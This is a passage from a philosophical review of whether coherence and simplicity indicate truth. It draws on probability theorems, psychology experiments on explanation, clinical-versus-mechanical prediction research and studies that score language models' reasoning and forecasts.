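In the valleys, *x* is known and fixed, but people are often unsure how good their sources are and change their minds as reports come in. Olsson proved a related result for the simplest case of this situation, in which two witnesses say the same thing.

Suppose that two witnesses separately pick the same man from a police line-up that includes the culprit. All the men are equally likely to be guilty. With probability *r*, a witness is reliable and always recognises the culprit. Otherwise she picks someone at random. If *h* is the prior probability that the man is guilty, the probability after both witnesses have picked him is

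[*h* + *r*(1 − *h*)]² / [*h* + *r*²(1 − *h*)]

The table compares a line-up of ten men, where *h* is 0.1, with a line-up of four, where *h* is 0.25:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Probability of guilt, ten men | Probability of guilt, four men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

A longer line-up makes each man less likely to be guilty at the start, but it also makes two witnesses who are guessing less likely to pick the same man. The first effect is stronger when the witnesses are probably guessing, and the second is stronger when they have a good chance of being reliable.

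In general, the probability of guilt falls as *h* increases to *r*/(1 + *r*), then rises. As *r* goes from 0 to 1, this turning point moves from 0 to one half. So for any two values of *h* below one half, the smaller gives the higher probability of guilt at some values of *r*, and the larger does at others. A measure of coherence takes no account of *r*, so here it can depend only on *h*. Olsson shows that every such measure must sometimes rank the line-ups wrongly unless it gives every *h* the same score. Shogenji's measure is 1/*h*, so it is 10 for the long line-up and 4 for the short one, which is the wrong ranking when *r* is 0.1. Overlap is always 1 because the witnesses agree completely, so it never ranks the line-ups wrongly but gives no guidance on which pair of witnesses to believe.

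Unlike Bovens and Hartmann, Olsson lets the prior probability of the claims vary. Some defenders of coherence object that a fair comparison would keep more things fixed. Olsson replies that coherence measures like Shogenji's partly measure prior probability, so keeping it fixed would also limit how much coherence could vary.

Olsson takes his theorem to support the British philosopher A. C. Ewing, who suggested in 1934 that no formula could fully capture coherence. Putnam's view sounds similar, but he thought coherence is a real value that people can recognise without a formula. Olsson thinks philosophers have asked for something contradictory, and that nothing could do what they want coherence to do, "just as there are no square circles". If Olsson is right, good judgment can't detect such a thing either. But he was looking for a property of the claims alone that would rank them correctly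 whatever the sources were like. A scientist who says that some results fit together usually also knows something about the laboratories they came from, and the theorem doesn't show that her overall judgment is unreliable.

### Coherence as a sign of reliable sources

Coherence might instead be evidence about the sources' reliability. Schubert and Olsson first proposed this idea in 2007 and develop it in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (2013). They call a measure of coherence *reliability conducive* if greater coherence on that measure always makes the witnesses more likely to be reliable, other things being equal.

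Shogenji's measure passes this test in the line-ups. If each witness had a 0.1 chance of being reliable, their agreement raises it to 0.17 with ten men but only to 0.13 with four. If the chance was 0.5, it rises to 0.85 with ten men and 0.71 with four. Agreement raises the chance more in the longer line-up for every *r* between 0 and 1, because witnesses who are guessing are less likely to pick the same man from ten than from four. So when *r* is 0.1, picking the same man from the longer line-up is better evidence that the witnesses are reliable, even though the man is less likely to be guilty. Schubert (2012), in *Coherence reasoning and reliability*, defends Shogenji's measure on grounds of this kind.

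The result does not extend to every set of claims. In *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, Schubert (2012) proved that no coherence measure is reliability conducive in general. His proof compares three unrelated claims with three that support one another in pairs but can't all be true.

For an example of the second kind, suppose that exactly two people robbed a shop. Each pair among the three friends Ann, Bob and Carl has a 0.05 probability of being the robbers. Otherwise the robbers were two strangers. Ann's prior probability of being a robber is 0.1, but it rises to 0.5 if Bob was one. Three witnesses name Ann, Bob and Carl respectively, so at least one witness is wrong.

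If each witness has a 0.1 chance of being reliable, judged by her own report alone, hearing all three reports raises that chance to about 0.15, because any two of the reports fit together so well. If the chance starts at 0.9, hearing all three lowers it to about 0.66, because the three reports cannot all be true. Three reports about unrelated matters would leave the chance unchanged in both cases. A measure that ranks either set of reports as more coherent than the other will therefore be wrong, in one of the two cases, about which witnesses are more likely to be reliable.

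Schubert and Olsson show that Shogenji's measure is still useful here if one applies it to the smaller groups of claims as well as to the whole set. A witness's reliability, given all the reports, depends only on these scores and on how reliable each witness seemed from her own report. This result relies on three assumptions:

- Each report depends only on whether its own claim is true and whether that witness is reliable, not on what the others say.
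- One witness's reliability is no evidence about another's, or about which claims are true.
- All the witnesses seem equally reliable when one considers only their own reports.

Real witnesses often break the first of these by talking to one another, and the physicist dating medieval manuscripts would break it too if she adjusted her results to match the scholar's list.

### When the sources stand or fall together

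The second assumption fails if the witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable, as when one person makes every report. Schubert and Olsson prove that in this case Shogenji's measure is reliability conducive for any set of claims, provided that the other independence conditions still hold.

The nurse who reported two symptoms shows why. Suppose she either examined the patient carefully or filled in the form at random, choosing each symptom independently and as often as it occurs among patients. If she examined him, the probability that she reports both symptoms is P(A and B). If she guessed, it is P(A) × P(B). Shogenji's measure is the first probability divided by the second, so it measures how many times more likely her report is if she examined the patient than if she guessed.

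If the chance that she had examined him was initially 0.1, her report of the two rare symptoms, with a score of 50, raises it to about 0.85. Her report of the common symptoms, with a score of 1.8, raises it to only about 0.17. Overlap would have been a poor guide to her reliability, because it was much higher for the common symptoms.

The calculation assumes that a nurse who doesn't examine the patient chooses each symptom separately. If she copied the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, they would fit together whether or not the patient had them, so a coherent form would be little evidence that she had examined him. The same caution applies to other sources that can make their own claims fit together, such as a forger or a language model whose answers researchers test for consistency. Historians therefore have good reason to compare a laboratory notebook with letters other people wrote,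 rather than just checking that it agrees with itself.

Shogenji (2007), in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, explains why people associate coherence with truth, and his explanation counts against coherence theories of justification. In his model, coherence is a sign that each claim has stronger support of its own. That support makes the conclusion more probable, and the fit between the claims adds nothing further. A reliabilist can accept this, because it makes coherence useful as evidence about how good the sources are.

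### Coherence as a rule of thumb

The impossibility theorems concern measures that are never wrong in the stated conditions, but a reliabilist asks only for a method that is usually right. Schubert and Olsson describe computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which coherence correlated significantly with likelihood of truth, although more coherent sets were not always more likely to be true. They suggest that coherence could be a useful rule of thumb when it is easier to judge than truth. Hartmann and Trpin also propose a new overlap-based measure and report that it tracks truth better than rival measures.

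These results support the view that coherence can have a success rate, but the rate depends on which cases the researchers simulate. A measure that always favoured North over South would be right in every case if *x* were always above 0.2, and wrong in every case if *x* were always below 0.2. Anyone applying a simulated success rate to chemistry would have to show that the simulated sources and claims resemble those in chemistry, which is the reference class problem again.

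Trpin and Justin study a more modest use of coherence in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*. They simulate agents who receive evidence that may be noisy or biased. Some agents treat a drop in coherence as a warning that something has gone wrong, even if they can't tell what. Similarly, when one reading disagrees with all her others, a chemist checks the instrument before changing her theory. For this she needs to know how often such a drop in coherence comes from a faulty instrument rather than a real discovery, which she can learn from her laboratory's records. She can do this without a measure that ranks every possible set of claims.

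## Studies of human judgment and of simple prediction rules

A chemist can learn from her records how often a surprising reading comes from a faulty instrument. Psychologists have collected comparable evidence about human judgment. Their experiments on explanation test Putnam's claim that standards of simplicity depend on the topic. Psychologists have also compared experts with explicit rules, which bears on whether a formula can replace an expert's sense of what is reasonable.

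### How much people will pay for simplicity

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked university students to diagnose an imaginary alien with two symptoms. The students could explain the symptoms with one disease that causes both or with two diseases that cause one each. Lombrozo invented the diseases so that nobody could draw on medical knowledge. When she didn't say how common the diseases were, 96% of the students chose the single disease.

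This may just reflect the probabilities. If each disease affects one alien in 15 and the diseases are independent, only one alien in 225 has both of the others. Lombrozo therefore ran a second experiment, in which she told 144 students how many of the 750 aliens had each disease. She used eight sets of numbers, and in most of them the two-disease explanation was more probable. In the most extreme set, 50 aliens had the single disease, and 610 and 620 had the other two. The probability of having both of the others was (610/750) × (620/750), or about 0.67, compared with 0.067 for the single disease. Even so, 39% of the students who saw these numbers found the single disease the more satisfying explanation.

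Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices across all eight sets. The students chose roughly as if they had multiplied the odds of the simple explanation by four (margin of error 2.3 to 6), so the complex explanation had to be about four times as probable before they chose it as often as the simple one. If both explanations were equally probable, about 79% of students would choose the simple one.

If the students wanted the more probable explanation, the extra factor of four was a mistake, because multiplying the two probabilities already penalises an explanation for needing two diseases. About half the students gave probability as their reason.

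Another experiment, with 48 students, suggests why people make this mistake. Lombrozo used numbers that made the complex explanation one and a half times as probable as the simple one. In the earlier experiment, 61% had chosen the simple explanation with these numbers. When she also told students how many aliens had each pair of diseases, so that they didn't have to multiply, only 17% chose it. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made much less difference. Most of these students seem to have used simplicity as a substitute for a probability they hadn't worked out, which fits Clendinnen's view that people value simplicity as a means to successful prediction.

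The preference also affected what people remembered. Lombrozo showed 108 other students individual aliens testing positive or negative for each disease, then asked how common each disease was. In one condition, the single disease affected about 7% of the aliens and the complex explanation was twice as probable as the simple one. Students who chose the complex explanation estimated on average that the single disease affected 8% of the aliens, while those who chose the simple explanation estimated 19%. Anyone who checks a preference for simplicity against remembered cases may therefore be relying on memories that the preference has altered. This is a psychological version of Firth's problem, though written records would remove most of it.

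The size of the preference depends on the task. In the experiment with individual aliens, the extra factor fell from about four to about two. Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) found that children preferred one cause to two, while adults in their study relied on probability alone.

### Physical and social subjects

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, tested whether the preference for simple explanations changes with the subject matter. They expected it to, because real causes often fail to produce their effects, and two causes may then account for the evidence better than one. Lombrozo's experiments left out this advantage of complex explanations. Her diseases always caused their symptoms, so both explanations fitted the evidence perfectly.

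Researchers asked 80 participants about elves with imaginary diseases, excluding nine who failed a memory check. Some participants judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one particular disease or two others. Others judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the other two was more likely to develop two particular symptoms. Participants thought the single disease was more common, but that the two diseases together were more likely to produce the symptoms. They had no numbers to base their answers on, so they were using simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable before considering the evidence, and complexity as a sign that it would fit the evidence.

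Johnson and colleagues then put the same two questions to 240 people, of whom they excluded 66, about twelve more realistic cases. One of the physical cases concerned abnormal patterns in ultraviolet waves, and one of the social cases concerned the strengths of volleyball teams. In a final study with 479 people, of whom they excluded 89, they asked directly which explanation was most likely. Half of these participants read that the causes always produced their effects. The other half read that the causes worked 80% or 90% of the time, with the figures chosen so that both explanations fitted about equally well. The table gives the average answers on a scale from −5, for the simple explanation, to 5, for the complex one:

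| Subject | More common beforehand | Better fit to the evidence | Most likely explanation, causes always work | Most likely explanation, causes usually work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | −1.11 | 0.10 | −2.76 | −2.15 |
| Biological | −0.90 | 0.29 | −2.59 | −2.15 |
| Artefacts | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Social | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

People preferred simple explanations most strongly for physical subjects and least strongly for social ones. The difference was moderate, and in the final study people still favoured the simple explanation in every subject. Each subject had only three cases, so the averages may partly reflect peculiarities of individual cases, such as the one about volleyball. But when Johnson and colleagues asked other people whether each kind of event usually has one cause or several, the answers differed between subjects in a similar way and helped explain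 the differences in preference.

People's standards of simplicity therefore do vary by topic, as Putnam claimed. But the variation seems to come partly from beliefs about how many causes events of a given kind usually have. Norton would expect this, since he thinks simplicity stands in for facts about a subject. The experiments also show that researchers can measure judgments of simplicity by topic, though they measured how strong the preference for simplicity was, not how often it was right.

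### What people prefer and what works

Lombrozo could tell which students had chosen the less probable explanation because she had made up the frequencies. Johnson and colleagues had no *answer key*, a set of answers accepted as correct, for their questions about ultraviolet waves or volleyball teams, so their results don't show whether people are right to relax their preference for simplicity when they think about society.

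Suppose that 80% of puzzling physical events have a single cause and 20% have two, and that social events are split evenly between the two kinds. If both kinds of explanation fit the evidence equally well, the best policy is to favour single causes by four to one in physics and not at all in social matters. Someone who favours them by four to one in physics and two to one in social matters has adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. Someone who favours them by four to one in both subjects has a constant standard that works well only in physics. To find the right figures, researchers would need many events whose causes they had established in some other way.

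The subject may matter less than how the causes are connected. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared simple and complex explanations in three arrangements of causes and effects. The preference for the simple explanation was strongest when two causes would explain two independent effects, as in Lombrozo's experiments. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and in the third arrangement, people preferred the complex explanation. A measure of people's preference for simplicity based on only one of these arrangements would not apply to the others.

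*Inside Ockham's Razor* examines how people think about the causes an explanation leaves out. Suppose that, in the alien example, the single disease affects 30% of the aliens and each of the other two affects 50%. The single disease is then more common (30%) than the combination of the other two (25%). But "the single disease and neither of the others" has a probability of only 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.075, whereas "the other two and not the single disease" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.175. Which explanation is more probable therefore depends on whether the explanations rule out the remaining causes or just don't mention them. Neuroscience News reports three studies, with 982 Americans, in which the explanations did rule them out. People tended to ignore this information, which could lead them to prefer the simpler explanation when it was less probable.

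Part of the preference for simple explanations may have nothing to do with truth. According to Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, Ori Friedman and colleagues described simple and complex ways of producing an outcome to 2,820 people in seven experiments. They asked which was more appealing, either as an explanation of the outcome or as a way of bringing it about. The answers were similar, so Friedman and colleagues suggest that people like simple explanations because they like efficient methods in general. If so, a high score for simplicity in such an experiment partly reflects a practical preference, like an engineer's preference for equations that are quick to compute.

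### What scientists value

These participants were students and members of the public, who may not judge theories as scientists do. In *Theoretical Virtues*, Schindler (2022) surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers about what makes a good theory. The three groups had very similar orders of preference among the qualities of theories. All three preferred parsimony in a theory's principles to parsimony in what it assumes to exist. They differed on whether simplicity is an epistemic value. Social scientists were especially likely to think it is, and philosophers were not.

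Laypeople relax their preference for simplicity in social matters, as with the volleyball teams, yet social scientists are the most inclined to treat simplicity as a sign of truth. The two results are compatible, because Johnson and colleagues counted causes, while a social scientist may be thinking of statistical models with few parameters. But they are a reason not to infer how specialists judge from how laypeople do.

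Schindler takes the shared order to mean that theory choice is much more determinate than some philosophers have suggested. The shared order does narrow the disagreement Kuhn described, but scientists who share it can still choose different theories. In the earlier example, theory A scores 9 for simplicity and 5 for accuracy, theory B scores 6 and 7, and a scientist who counts accuracy twice chooses B. A scientist who multiplies accuracy by only 1.2 also ranks it above simplicity, but she chooses A, by 15 points to 14.4.

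A survey also can't show that scientists' shared preferences are good ones. Astronomers once agreed, for example, that planets move in circles. Testing a standard requires comparing the judgments people make with it to the outcomes. Psychologists have done this on a large scale, but outside theoretical science.

### Experts against rules

A parole board that wants to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend can read his file, discuss it and form an impression, or it can assign points for such factors as his age and previous convictions and add them up. Psychologists call the first method *clinical* and the second *mechanical*. The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two in a 1954 book. He found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strict he was about what to include, and in all but one the mechanical predictions were about as accurate as the clinical ones or more accurate.

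Later reviews drew on far more evidence. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* covered 136 studies of many kinds of prediction and reported that the mechanical method was almost always equal or superior. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a statistical analysis of studies of health and behaviour published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, clinical judgment was more accurate in no more than 5% of the 136 studies, while Grove, Zald and colleagues' own analyses found it substantially better in 6% to 16%.

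The formulas' average advantage of 10% is modest, and in many studies clinicians and formulas did about equally well. But a clinician takes years to train, while a formula can cost almost nothing to apply, so the formula is the more practical choice even when the two perform equally well.

One reason for the result is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a tired psychiatrist may not. People also tend to be better at gathering relevant facts than at combining them. An interviewer may notice that an applicant is evasive about his last job, which no formula could do unaided, but then give that evasiveness far too much weight.

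Putnam complained that nobody had reduced judgments of reasonableness to a rule, but these studies raise a different question. The parole board's points system leaves out most of what an experienced member would consider reasonable, and it may still predict reoffending better than she does. If people want accurate predictions, they can replace her judgment with the points system without first analysing how she makes it.

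### Dawes's equal weights

One might expect such formulas to succeed because statisticians choose the weights carefully. In 1979 the American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the weights hardly matter. An equal-weight model puts every predictor on a common scale, reverses those that count against the outcome, and adds them up. Dawes compared these models with experts and with *regression*, a standard method that finds the weights that best fit past cases. He tested the regression weights on new cases, as one has to if the aim is prediction. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome, where 0 is worthless and 1 is perfect:

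| Prediction | Experts | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' marks at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

At Oregon, the expert was the admissions committee, and the model added together each applicant's test score, undergraduate marks and the selectivity of their college. The model's correlation was more than twice the committee's. It also predicted better than regression, which overfitted because it was based on only about a hundred students. The psychiatric data covered more than 800 patients, which was enough for regression to find good weights, and there regression predicted clearly better than the simple sum.

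The simplest rule was therefore best only when there was little data. A statistician could have predicted this from learning theory without knowing anything about students or psychosis, so a general argument explains part of the variation between subjects here.

The Oregon model would have been useless with irrelevant predictors, and people had to choose the relevant ones. Dawes thought experts were good at knowing which variables to look at and in which direction each one counts. On his account, people use their sense of what is relevant to build the formula, which then combines the variables better than they would. This partly supports Putnam, because nobody used a formula to decide that undergraduate marks are relevant to success in graduate school.

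### Where simple rules lose

Rules often beat experts, but this doesn't show that simple rules beat complicated ones. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong argued for that further claim in a 2015 review of forecasting research. They called a method simple if the people who use the forecasts can understand it. They found 32 papers with 97 comparisons, and the balance of evidence didn't favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity increased the error by 27% on average.

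Forecasting competitions provide a stricter test, because the organisers withhold the later part of each data series and score everyone on the same cases. In the best-known competitions, which the forecaster Spyros Makridakis began, simple methods did very well for decades. The M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000 series from fields such as finance, industry and demography. Its benchmark was the average of three versions of *exponential smoothing*, a simple method that gives more weight to recent observations. Six entries that relied on machine learning alone all did worse than the benchmark. But the winner, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, had an error almost 10% lower than the benchmark's.

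Two years later, entrants in the M5 competition forecast daily sales at the American retailer Walmart across 42,840 related series. This time the best entries were machine-learning methods that combined large numbers of decision trees, and the winner's error was about 22% lower than the best simple benchmark's. These methods could learn from thousands of products at once, so they could use the fact that a holiday affects most of them, which a method that treats each product separately cannot do.

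Green and Armstrong's conclusion was too general, at least for data of this kind. But only about 7.5% of the 5,507 teams in M5 beat the best benchmark, which used exponential smoothing. A shopkeeper who picked a team's method at random would nearly always have done worse than with that benchmark. Someone who can't tell a good complicated method from a bad one may therefore be wise to use a simple one, even in a field where the most accurate method is complicated.

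In the M6 competition, held from 2022 to 2023, teams forecast how 100 shares and funds would rank by return. Most teams failed to beat a benchmark that gave every asset an equal chance of finishing in each fifth of the ranking. The advantage of complexity thus varied between competitions. Retail sales have strong regularities common to many products, while share prices have very few that other investors haven't already used. This supports Norton's claim that facts about the subject determine whether a preference for simplicity helps.

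### Bishop and Trout's theory of good reasoning

In their 2005 book *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop, whose examples of Sandra and Paula appeared earlier, and J. D. Trout build a theory of knowledge on this research. They object to the usual way of testing a theory of justification, by whether it matches philosophers' verdicts on imaginary cases. They argue that those verdicts are the sort of expert impression that Meehl taught people to distrust. They start instead from advice that psychologists can support with evidence, such as using a prediction rule in place of an interview, and look for the principles that explain why it is good advice.

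They call the result *strategic reliabilism*. It says that excellent reasoning is the efficient use of reliable strategies on significant problems. There are three requirements:

- The strategy must be robustly reliable, meaning that it gives a high proportion of true answers across the range of situations in which the person is likely to use it.
- It must be efficient, because time spent on one problem is not available for others.
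- The problem must be worth solving. A man who counts the blades of grass on his lawn with perfect accuracy is not reasoning excellently.

Suppose a doctor has an hour for 12 patients. A thorough assessment takes 30 minutes and is right 90% of the time, while a decision tree takes five minutes and is right 85% of the time. If she assesses two patients thoroughly and guesses on the other ten with a 50% chance of being right, she can expect 6.8 correct judgments (1.8 + 5). If she uses the tree for all 12, she can expect 10.2. Goldman's original theory would make her beliefs from the thorough assessment more justified, but unlike Bishop and Trout's theory, it doesn't cover how she should spend the hour.

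Under the theory, simplicity matters, but not for its own sake. A simple rule often takes little effort to use, and it may be as reliable as a complicated one. When it is less reliable, the effort it saves may or may not make up for the difference.

Bishop and Trout, unlike Goldman, do not try to avoid evaluative terms. They say that a problem is significant to the extent that a person has good reasons, moral or practical, to spend effort on it. Their theory is naturalistic because it relies on psychological evidence, not because it reduces all norms to facts about frequencies. Putnam could accept much of it, but he would point out that "good reasons" is close to the notion he said nobody had reduced. He would add that somebody still has to specify the range of situations in which a person is likely to use a strategy, which is another reference class.

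People also have to decide when to abandon a rule. In an example of Meehl's, a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that he has just broken his leg. It would be foolish to trust the formula. Yet experts who may overrule a formula tend to do so too often, because most of the cases they take for exceptions like this one are not. Bishop and Trout therefore advise people to be very reluctant to overrule a formula. This is sound advice about parole, where overruling the formula has tended to make predictions worse, but people must still recognise the real exceptions for themselves.

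### From predictions to theories

Every comparison described here involves many similar cases and outcomes that are known soon enough to check the predictions. Einstein's acceptance of general relativity did not meet these conditions, so one could accept all of Meehl's and Dawes's findings and still think Putnam was right about theories.

The fact that Einstein's choice happened only once doesn't rule out using frequencies to guide it. Meehl answered the same objection from clinicians who said that statistics don't apply to an individual patient. He asked them to imagine playing Russian roulette once, with either one bullet in the gun or five. Everyone would choose the gun with one bullet. Frequencies can guide a unique choice when it belongs to a class whose frequencies people know. However, theories of gravity don't form an obvious class the way the chambers of a revolver do.

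Dawes's equal weights look more promising because they don't require a track record. Physicists could score each theory on accuracy, simplicity, scope and so on, and add up the scores. If the weights hardly matter, Kuhn's problem of how to weigh the criteria is much less serious.

Whether the weights matter depends on how the criteria are related. Suppose one scientist weighs simplicity and accuracy equally and another counts accuracy twice, with both criteria on a common scale. If the two criteria have a correlation of 0.5 across the available theories, the scientists' total scores will have a correlation of 0.98, and the scientists will hardly ever disagree. If simple theories tend to be inaccurate, with a correlation of −0.8 between the criteria, the totals will have a correlation of only 0.71. Dawes's predictors were mostly positively correlated, since students with good marks usually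 have good test scores too. Kuhn was interested in disputes in which the criteria conflict, and in those the choice of weights can decide which theory scores higher.

An equal-weight model would also need a score for simplicity. The committee at Oregon could read an applicant's test score off a form, but people could reasonably disagree about whether Einstein's theory or Whitehead's was simpler.

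Much of science lies between these extremes. A drug company that screens thousands of compounds a year can record how plausible its chemists found each one, compare those judgments with a formula's predictions, and learn within a few years which did better. An agency that funds hundreds of small experiments could do the same with its reviewers. In such settings the success rate of plausibility judgments can be measured, and the research since Meehl gives managers good reason to expect that a formula will match or beat the experts. That research is much less helpful to a physicist choosing between two theories of gravity, because she has neither a list of comparable past choices nor an agreed way to score the theories.

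## Scoring coherence and simplicity in language models' reasoning

Researchers who study language models can test a scoring rule on many comparable cases, unlike a physicist choosing between theories of gravity. They can have a model explain possible answers to thousands of questions they already know the answers to, score each explanation by a fixed rule, and count how often the right answer gets the higher score. They can then repeat the test in another subject to see whether the rule still works.

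### Explanations of everyday events

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, tried this with questions about everyday causes and effects. Each question described an event and offered two possible causes or effects. For example, a man drops a glass, and it either shatters or melts. A model wrote an explanation for each answer as a series of "if... then" steps, and software scored both explanations:

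- Consistency: a model translated the explanation into formal logic, and a program checked whether the answer followed from the event.
- Parsimony: the program counted the rules it needed for this proof. It also counted the new nouns, meaning those in the explanation that were in neither the event nor the answer.
- Coherence: a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored each step, and the explanation received the average.
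- Uncertainty: another model rated how much the explanation hedged, with words such as "probably".

The table shows how often each score picked the right answer on 500 questions from each of two collections, COPA and E-CARE. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Score | COPA, GPT-3.5 | COPA, Llama 2 13B | E-CARE, GPT-3.5 | E-CARE, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51% | 52% | 54% | 54% |
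| Number of rules | 67% | 53% | 66% | 56% |
| New nouns | 67% | 63% | 66% | 57% |
| Coherence | 66% | 66% | 56% | 57% |
| Uncertainty | 70% | 65% | 59% | 56% |
| All combined | 77% | 74% | 74% | 70% |

Consistency was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones because the models could construct a valid proof of either. Simplicity worked better, since explanations of wrong answers needed about 6% more rules and introduced about 10% more new nouns. But counting rules worked much better on GPT-3.5's explanations than on Llama's, although the questions were the same. The score's reliability therefore depended on which model wrote the explanations, as well as on what they were about.

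The combined score also did better than GPT-3.5 when researchers simply asked the model which of its two explanations was more plausible. GPT-3.5 was right 59% of the time on COPA and 43% on E-CARE. The combined score's advantage resembles Meehl's finding that formulas often beat overall impressions. However, when the researchers judged the explanations themselves, they were right at least 90% of the time. They knew, for example, that glasses shatter, whereas none of the scores checked whether an explanation's claims were true.

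Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at writing short, confident explanations of wrong answers. The hedging score is especially vulnerable to this because it measures an explanation's tone, not its content.

### Choosing the simplest hypothesis

Dalal and colleagues used simplicity to find the right answer, while Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models find the simplest hypothesis. They invented kinds of creature so that models couldn't rely on facts from their training data. In one puzzle, rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist. All three are "rainy". The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy. Saying that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy would also explain the observations, but it takes three hypotheses instead of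 one.

Sun and Saparov checked whether a model's hypotheses explained every observation and whether they exactly matched the simplest set. They also scored the quality of each valid set by taking the average number of times its hypotheses are used to explain the observations and dividing it by the same average for the simplest set. In one of their examples, the simplest set has three hypotheses, each used three times, for an average of 3. A model's set has five hypotheses, used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, for an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3, or 0.67. A set that just restated the observations would use each hypothesis once and score 0.33.

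With a single hypothesis to find and one level of creatures, all the models were right more than 80% of the time. The puzzles became much harder when there were several hypotheses to find. Adding a second level of creatures then reduced most models' accuracy from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of hypotheses rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. Some models reversed a rule, for example proposing that all rompuses are dalpists when in fact all dalpists are rompuses. Others added a rule about rompuses after giving one that covered all dalpists.

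In the latest version of the study, Sun and Saparov added the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4, which did consistently better than Llama 3 70B. On puzzles with few levels, they often found hypotheses that explained nearly everything. They matched the simplest set of hypotheses less often than that, and the gap grew as the puzzles became more complicated. Further training on similar puzzles improved a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 11 percentage points on the easiest puzzles but only 1.5 on the hardest.

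As a check on the quality score, three people with graduate degrees chose the best of three sets of hypotheses for each of 100 puzzles. The score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length alone. But they were instructed to prefer concise hypotheses, so the match shows that the score captures a shared idea of conciseness, not that concise hypotheses are true.

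The puzzles can't provide that evidence either, because Sun and Saparov built each imaginary world around a few general rules and then hid them, so the simplest hypothesis is right by design. Norton would ask whether dalpists are more like bismuth, where a few samples support a general rule, or like wax, where they don't, and nothing in the puzzle answers that question. The test measures whether models can apply one formal standard of simplicity, but it doesn't show whether they should apply that standard.

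### Consistent forecasts

Researchers can check a forecaster's consistency before anyone knows what will happen. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models separate questions whose probabilities should be consistent with one another, and measured how inconsistent the models' answers were.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a strike will end this week and, when asked separately, 0.5 that it won't. The two should add up to 1. If the model had to buy bets at these prices, a gambler could sell it both for £1.20 and would have to pay out only £1, whatever happened to the strike. Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit that such a gambler could guarantee. They assumed a market in which prices change as people trade, which makes the profit smaller. If *p* is the forecast that the event will happen and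 *q* the forecast that it won't, the profit is

−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

For the strike, this is −2 ln(√0.35 + √0.15), or about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. The sum of forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because an error of that size counts for more when a forecaster claims to be nearly certain.

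They used ten checks of this kind on eight models, some with and some without step-by-step reasoning. They then compared the results with the models' *Brier scores*, which measure accuracy by the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. One set of questions came from forecasting websites and the other from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

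| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check compares three forecasts. If the probability of a drought is 0.4, and the probability that wheat prices will rise if there is a drought is 0.5, then the probability of both should be 0.2. This check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, whereas better scores on the negation check went with higher accuracy on one set and lower accuracy on the other. One possible reason is that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation check but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

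More capable models may be better at both consistency and forecasting, which would explain part of the correlation. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency predicted accuracy somewhat better than general ability did. The comparison involved few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for later forecasters.

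Even if consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent may not improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asks a model several related questions, finds the consistent forecasts that the gambler would trade towards, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question. The model became more consistent on the checks used in the correction, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

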